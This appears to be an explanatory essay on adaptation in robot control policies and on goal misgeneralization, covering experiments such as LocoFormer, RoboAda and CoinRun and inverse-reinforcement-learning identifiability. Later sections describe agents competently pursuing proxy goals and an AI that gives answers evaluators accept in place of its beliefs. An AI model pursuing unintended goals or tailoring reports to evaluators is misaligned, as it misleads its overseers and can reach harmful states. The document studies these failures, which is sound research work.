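OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) contains the most direct tests of memory among these older experiments. A recurrent policy, whose weights stay fixed during the test, turns a cube in a robotic hand. In simulation, the researchers ran 10,000 trials of 50 cube flips each. After the tenth and thirtieth flips, they erased the policy's memory, randomly chose new physics settings, or disabled a random joint.

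Without any interference, the first flip took longest, and the time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds over the next few flips before levelling off at about 4 seconds. This improvement lasted far longer than a policy needs to work out how fast the cube is moving. When the researchers erased the policy's memory, the next flip took longer again, although the physics had not changed. The delay was smaller than at the beginning, which they attribute to the cube already being in a good position in the hand. For the same reason, the policy hardly ever dropped the cube after an erasure.

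New physics also slowed the policy, and it made failures more likely than erasing the policy's memory did. This is consistent with a policy that adapts, because a memory of the old physics can be worse than no memory. After a joint stopped working, failures jumped and then gradually became rarer, but the policy never did as well as in trials that began with the same kind of fault. The researchers suggest that its memory may have locked in some information about the intact hand, or that the policy had less time to learn about the fault. If the first explanation is right, the policy is not fully compatibly adaptive in Gaines's sense, because adapting to the intact hand interfered with adapting to the fault.

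The study reports the time per flip separately from the probability of failure, which distinguishes a faster return from a wider basin. The times come only from trials that completed all 50 flips. Otherwise, the average time could fall just because trials in slower environments failed and dropped out. Suppose half of the environments allow a flip every 4 seconds and never cause a failure, while the other half need 6 seconds and end a tenth of their remaining trials at each flip. The average among surviving trials would fall from 5 seconds to about 4.5 after ten flips, even if no policy learned anything.

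The researchers also trained a small separate network to predict physical properties from the policy's memory. At the start of a run, its predictions were little better than guessing. Later it correctly classified the cube as larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time, but it got the cube's mass right only 50–60% of the time. They think the policy mainly stores information useful for the task, since the cube's size affects how a face turns more than its mass does.

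The new physics in these tests came from the same ranges as in training. Properties such as cube size or gravity don't describe how a disabled joint changes what the hand can do. The researchers also tested the real hand in conditions further outside training, by putting a rubber glove on it and by strapping fingers together. The policy could still turn the cube, but they didn't measure how often it succeeded.

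### Longer memories and unfamiliar bodies

Early adaptive walking controllers, including Rapid Motor Adaptation, used a few hundred milliseconds of history. Meanwhile, work on simulated agents had shown that much longer memories could be useful. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced the Adaptive Agent, which trained on a vast range of tasks and learned to handle new ones about as quickly as people do by using a long record of its own experience. Machine-learning researchers call this *in-context* learning, because the network improves by using the experience in its input, without changing its weights.

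*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) applies the idea to walking. Its policy is a transformer that can use up to about 18 seconds of past observations. Training used about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. In training, the policy often had several attempts with the same body and kept its memory between them. Because the reward covered all the attempts together, a slightly worse early attempt could raise the total if it led to better later ones.

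The policy was tested in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that it had never trained on, with 1,000 random environments for each. The score is the distance travelled towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Average of ten robots | A1 (four legs) | TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
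| Short memory, but with the robot's geometry as input | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The policy in the third row could read only 64 steps of history, or about 1.3 seconds. Combined with a description of the body, this short history worked as well as a long memory on the A1 but was almost useless on the TRON1. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shortening the memory, because the policy was also given information about the body. It also lacks a memoryless policy with the same training. The recurrent network shows that a policy can have a memory without learning to use it well.

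Most of the test robots probably resemble some of the generated ones, but a few have features that the generator can't produce. The Berkeley Humanoid has two tilted hip axes, while the generated bipeds have at most one. Liu and colleagues also tested random robots whose physics varied twice as much as in training, which puts many of them clearly outside the training range. They varied how long the policy practised before a six-second run, and all four body types stayed up longer after more practice.

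This is good evidence of adaptation, because the weights never change and only the amount of experience differs. It is weaker evidence about the size of the basin, because a robot that stays up longer may fall from fewer starts or just fall later, and in the ten-robot test slow walkers lose points just as robots that fall do.

Liu and colleagues also damaged real robots. When they locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, shifted its weight back, and after two or three seconds walked on three legs, though none of the training robots had three legs. When they cut off the lower legs, the robot first stepped in place, then began to swing its thighs further and walked after seven or eight seconds. A two-legged robot without an ankle motor fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third, using its memory of the falls.

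In another demonstration, a rolling robot switched to walking when its wheels were locked, then returned to rolling when they were unlocked. Gaines's compatible adaptation requires this kind of sequence, but the Rubik's cube experiments never included restoring a disabled joint. These are individual demonstrations, though, without success rates or a count of attempts.

Nobody erased the policy's memory in these experiments. Liu and colleagues found that the network's average activity was similar for four humanoid robots in the first second and formed separate clusters by the fifth. However, different bodies produce different sensor readings, so some clustering would appear even in a network that did not use its memory. Replacing one robot's memory with another's would show whether the walking depends on it.

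*Gated Memory Policy* (2026) reports that simply giving a robot policy more history makes it worse at tasks that don't need any. The paper's policy has a gate that turns the memory on or off as needed. In one task, the robot pushes a cube, sees how far it slides, and adjusts the speed of its next push. A policy that starts each attempt with an empty memory can't make this adjustment, because it has no record of how far the cube slid.

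### Correcting a policy that stays frozen

In the newest experiments, the policy often stays fixed while a smaller system between it and the motors learns how the robot responds. *RoboAda*, from November 2026, adds such a system to five large robot policies that choose their movements mainly from camera images. A camera can't show that a joint has weakened or that a box is full of iron, so the policy usually plans the right movement but the robot carries it out wrongly.

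After each short burst of movement, the correction uses a model of the original, undamaged robot to calculate what command would have produced the observed motion on that robot. If the policy's command was 0.6 and the motion corresponds to a command of 0.3, the robot seems to be responding at half strength. RoboAda compares three hypotheses for each direction of movement: that nothing has changed, that the response has a new scale and offset, or that it also depends on the robot's state, as when the robot picks up a load. RoboAda gives more weight to hypotheses that predict new data correctly, then chooses the next commands to minimise the expected error under the weighted hypotheses.

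A robot at half strength needs a command of 0.8 to make a planned movement of 0.4. A planned movement of 0.7 would need a command of 1.4, so if commands are capped at 1, no correction can achieve it. The one-number system has the same limit when its motor is weak.

The tests cover eleven changes, including weak motors, delays, offsets and hidden loads. Adding memory raises average success across the five policies from 27.8% to 62.9%, with 4,400 paired episodes per policy. Each pair runs the same frozen policy from the same starting state, with and without the added memory, so the difference measures the memory's effect. The researchers tested Cosmos Policy most thoroughly, and for that policy they also adapted other methods to the same robot.

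| Method | Success under changed physics | Success under normal physics |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| In the style of Rapid Motor Adaptation | 44.8% | 90.0% |
| GrBAL, which retrains a model of the dynamics during the run | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | 69.6% | 95.0% |

GrBAL loses about 14 points when nothing is wrong with the robot. RoboAda avoids this loss by keeping "nothing has changed" among its hypotheses. A version without that hypothesis, which always fitted a scale and offset, performed the same under changed physics. But with random noise added to the movements, its success fell to 50.9% because it fitted the noise, compared with 58.9% for the frozen policy and 62.8% for the full version. A controller that always adapts can therefore have a smaller basin than one that can't adapt.

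In another comparison, RoboAda succeeded in 77.9% of tests, compared with 82.9% for a version given the true scale, offset and delay in advance and 29.2% for the frozen policy. So for changes of this type, a system that can learn does only slightly worse without being given the physics, and most of its remaining failures would occur even with that information.

None of the five policies had been trained on the changed physics. The correction system had been trained on synthetic robots with random scales, offsets and delays, which are similar kinds of changes, but never on data from the changed robots. Tests designed by other researchers, which added joint friction and errors in gravity compensation, are a better check on whether it generalises. In those tests, the correction system raised Cosmos Policy's success rate from 38.3% to 75.3%. It helped less when objects were a hundred times heavier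 than they looked, where success rose from 58.0% to 76.5%, and less still at two hundred times, where it rose from 36.8% to 45.0%.

It is less clear whether such a system should estimate physical quantities explicitly. *TAM* (2026) corrects a robot's motor torques using a long history of its movements. In 100 simulated pushing trials, a version that first estimated physical parameters succeeded 59 times. A version that computed the correction directly from the history succeeded 67 times, even without one of the full system's main inputs. The gap is small for 100 trials, but it suggests that a controller can adapt to the physics without estimating any named parameter.

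RoboAda's success rates have the same problem with time limits. In one example with a hidden load, the frozen policy runs out of time after 280 steps, while the corrected one finishes in 167. In another, with a weak joint, the frozen policy runs out of time after 520 steps, while the corrected one finishes in 217. The frozen policy is following the right route in both cases, so with more time it might have completed some of the episodes that only the corrected policy finished. Rerunning the same pairs with twice the time would show how many.

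## Whether the target stays the same across environments

RoboAda's success rates, like most results for trained policies, count how often a robot reached the target its designers intended. A robot that falls over therefore scores the same as one that walks steadily to the wrong place. But Flint's definition requires a system to keep tending towards the same target set, and the walking robot may have a wide basin of attraction around a different target set.

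The target of Flint's square-root program can easily change because the program stores the number 2 alongside its estimate. If someone overwrites the 2 with a 3, each step follows the slope 4x(x² − 3), and the estimate settles just as reliably at 1.732, the square root of 3. The program has done a new task if a user made the change, but it has computed the wrong number if a faulty memory chip did.

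When the environment changes, the target can stay the same, as when a robot with a locked knee keeps walking towards the same goal. Someone can also give the policy a new target along with the change. Or the policy can competently pursue a target that nobody asked for.

### Targets that come with the task

The target set T(e) can depend on the environment e to cover new tasks. The basin B(π, e) is then the set of starts from which the policy π reaches T(e).

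In the one-number system dx/dt = x + b·u, suppose a user can request any resting point g, and the controller applies u = −sign(x − g). If b = 1 and both g and the starting value of x are between −1 and 1, x moves toward g. The common basin for these goals is therefore (−1, 1), as wide as for the single target 0. A request for g = 1.5 fails from every start because the motor is too weak to hold x there.

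Flint's function from goals to objects describes this controller well. The function A takes a goal g and returns a controller A(g), which here is the rule −sign(x − g). The claim to test is

∃A ∀g ∀b: the controller A(g) brings x to g when the gain is b.

A receives the goal but not the gain. Adding g to the state as a coordinate would make the target the diagonal line x = g.

A policy may only partly follow the goal it is given. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent that reads its goal in a prompt and moves around a grid. When the agent needed a key to unlock a door on its way, it reached the goal every time. But a useless key also influenced the agent's behaviour, perhaps because the agent learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

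### When any outcome could be the target

If T(e) can be anything, every system that settles somewhere passes the test. Under a constant load d, the fixed law u = −2x comes to rest at x = d/2, while the integrator brings x to zero. If the target is T(d) = {d/2}, the fixed law reaches it from every start under every load, and the integrator reaches it only when d = 0. Each target is a single point, so Flint's requirement that the target set be smaller than the basin doesn't rule out this choice.

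The same problem arises with rewards instead of target sets. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that an agent with the same reward in every state has no reason to prefer any action. All behaviour is optimal for such an agent, so no number of experiments can rule out that the agent being observed has this kind of reward.

One remedy is to let the target depend on the environment only through the goal that somebody gave the policy. This excludes d/2, since nobody requested it, but also every target that a policy acquires by accident. A looser rule is to name one target in advance, such as "the coin" or "the right-hand end", and use it in every environment. This doesn't quite exclude "half the load", which is also a short description.

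A further test is whether the supposed target explains the behaviour better than a plain description of the policy. The law u = −2x fails this test because the formula already accounts for everything the system does. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) make the test precise by comparing two probabilities of an observed path. The first is its probability if an agent is seeking some goal, averaged over the possible goals. The second is its probability if the moves come from a fixed table, averaged over the possible tables. They computed the negative logarithm of each probability in a small grid where only single squares could be goals, so a lower number means a better explanation.

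| Behaviour after the change | As a goal-seeker | As a table of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 |
| Gets stuck when started elsewhere | 72 | 69 |

The method identifies a policy that competently seeks the wrong square. However, it needs prior probabilities for the goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments get larger.

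### The coin at the end of the level

The same paper gave the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

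An agent trained in a maze with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner after the cheese was moved. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials (excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem). A third task rewarded opening chests, each of which used up a key. After training with twice as many chests as keys, the agent went out of its way to collect every key, even when half of them were useless.

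The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still explains goal misgeneralization with the coin experiment, but how often an agent gets the coin can be a misleading sign of its goal. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Most of those coins were probably on the agent's route anyway.

### How variation in training separates targets

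If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward, so further training on those levels cannot separate them. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. With the cheese, however, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large region.

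*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), the study of average value and regret mentioned earlier, measured how much variation is needed. It calls a training level *distinguishing* if a policy can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still fall short on the intended one. With ordinary random sampling, the agent learned the intended goal only when about 10% of levels were distinguishing in two environments, and about 1% in the third. Rare levels, like rare reversed motors, barely affect the average. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of levels is distinguishing, pursuing the proxy lowers the average score by at most α.

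Regret-based training gives the policy more of the levels where its regret is high. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, worked even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The same method did worse than random sampling in the environment with keys and chests when it used a rougher estimate of the best score. Regret-based training can't give the policy more distinguishing levels if none ever occur and the method can't create them.

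Developers may be unable to separate some targets however much they vary the training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback contains no errors. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, but its developers have no measurements of sunshine. The targets "report what you believe" and "give the answer the evaluators would accept" earn the same reward whenever the evaluators are right.

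When training does not distinguish between several targets, something else determines which one the policy follows. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, 12 of them on one object and 96 on two objects in succession. They then had each agent choose between every pair of objects from a set of 24, many of them new. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between in training.

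Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem, so neither result looks like a general rule. Features of the first object also kept some of their value after training on the second. Brown and Young explain both patterns with a simple model in which training raises the value of the goal's features in proportion to how fast the network learns each one. If it learns shape four times as fast as colour, an object with only the right shape gets 80% of the goal's value, and one with only the right colour gets 20%. Training on a second object mostly does not change the values of unrelated features. The model, fitted to agents trained on one object, also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. These results all come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run per agent.

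### What an observer can infer

An observer who sees only behaviour has the same difficulty as the training process. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent always takes the shortest path to square X. It may value only X, or it may also value square Y, which lies on the way. The observer then moves the walls so that Y is 4 steps away and X is 11, and the agent chooses Y. If the agent discounts rewards by 20% per step and stays where it arrives, Y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of X.

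Amin and Singh prove that few experiments are needed if the observer can choose any dynamics. The observer first has the agent choose between paired states, which halves the candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. The observer then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a lottery over the best and worst states, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, this takes about 21 experiments. The method recovers the rewards up to a choice of units and zero point, unless the agent is indifferent to everything.

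In practice, observers usually can't choose the environments they see. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives an exact test for whether behaviour in two environments determines the rewards up to a constant. For each action a, let Tₐ be the table of transition probabilities and γ the discount factor. The observer places the blocks I − γTₐ from the two environments side by side and stacks the rows for all the actions. With n states, the behaviour is enough if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. If the two environments are identical, the rank is at most n, so seeing the second one adds nothing.

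The test always fails when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what the agent does. An agent that values sunshine behaves exactly like one that doesn't, no matter how many such environments the observer tries. The difference would appear only in an environment where the agent could control the weather.

Rolland and colleagues assume agents that usually, but not always, take the better action. This noise can be informative, because an agent that never errs reveals only which option it prefers, while one that errs less often when errors are worse also reveals how strong the preference is. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves that there are cases where adapting to new dynamics requires knowing the rewards, and where perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about them but noisy behaviour reveals them completely.

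Even an observer who knows the agent's goal may not be able to predict its choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI that chooses between two treatments and wants to make as many people well as possible. It knows exactly how both treatments affect its present patients. Suppose a new drug gives every patient a blood pressure that only 40% have naturally. Treatment 1 works for all of that 40%, and treatment 0 works for half of them. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond with their blood pressure changed, so the AI may expect treatment 1 to succeed in anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%. Because these ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either choice.

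Observing the AI in more environments narrows these ranges, but they widen again if the AI may be pursuing a proxy for health rather than health itself. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour in one environment does not rule out any decision.

### Failed robustness or a different optimizing system

Running past the coin can count as a failure of robustness. If the target set is "coin collected", moving the coin takes the system out of its basin, just as a drop in the motor's gain can. Langosco and colleagues partly adopt this view, since their definition of goal misgeneralization requires a low score on the original reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that they never define how low the score must be, and that *Goal Misgeneralization* doesn't set a reference value either.

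On the other view, nothing has failed, because Flint's system includes the environment, so a level with the coin moved is a different system with its own target set. Or the target may have been the right-hand end all along, and the designers could not tell this from the training levels. Rohin Shah supports this reading when he says that a major point of Flint's framework is to describe a system's observed behavior without assuming that a target is built into the AI.

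But a target identified after the fact should also predict what the agent does in a third environment. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so its target was neither the coin nor the wall. The best description seems to be "keep moving right". This is a direction, not a small set of states, so it is doubtful whether the agent has a target set in Flint's sense.

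For the claim that a basin has widened, the stricter view seems right, because otherwise a policy could widen its basin by changing its target. Similarly, when an AI joins a human who is trying to get something done, Flint suggests calling the AI aligned if it changes how quickly or robustly the combined system reaches its target set, but not the target set itself. Where the failed runs end also matters, because, as Langosco and colleagues argue, an incapable agent can only cause accidents, while one that capably pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. A tester can tell these cases apart by naming the target in advance and recording where every run ends.
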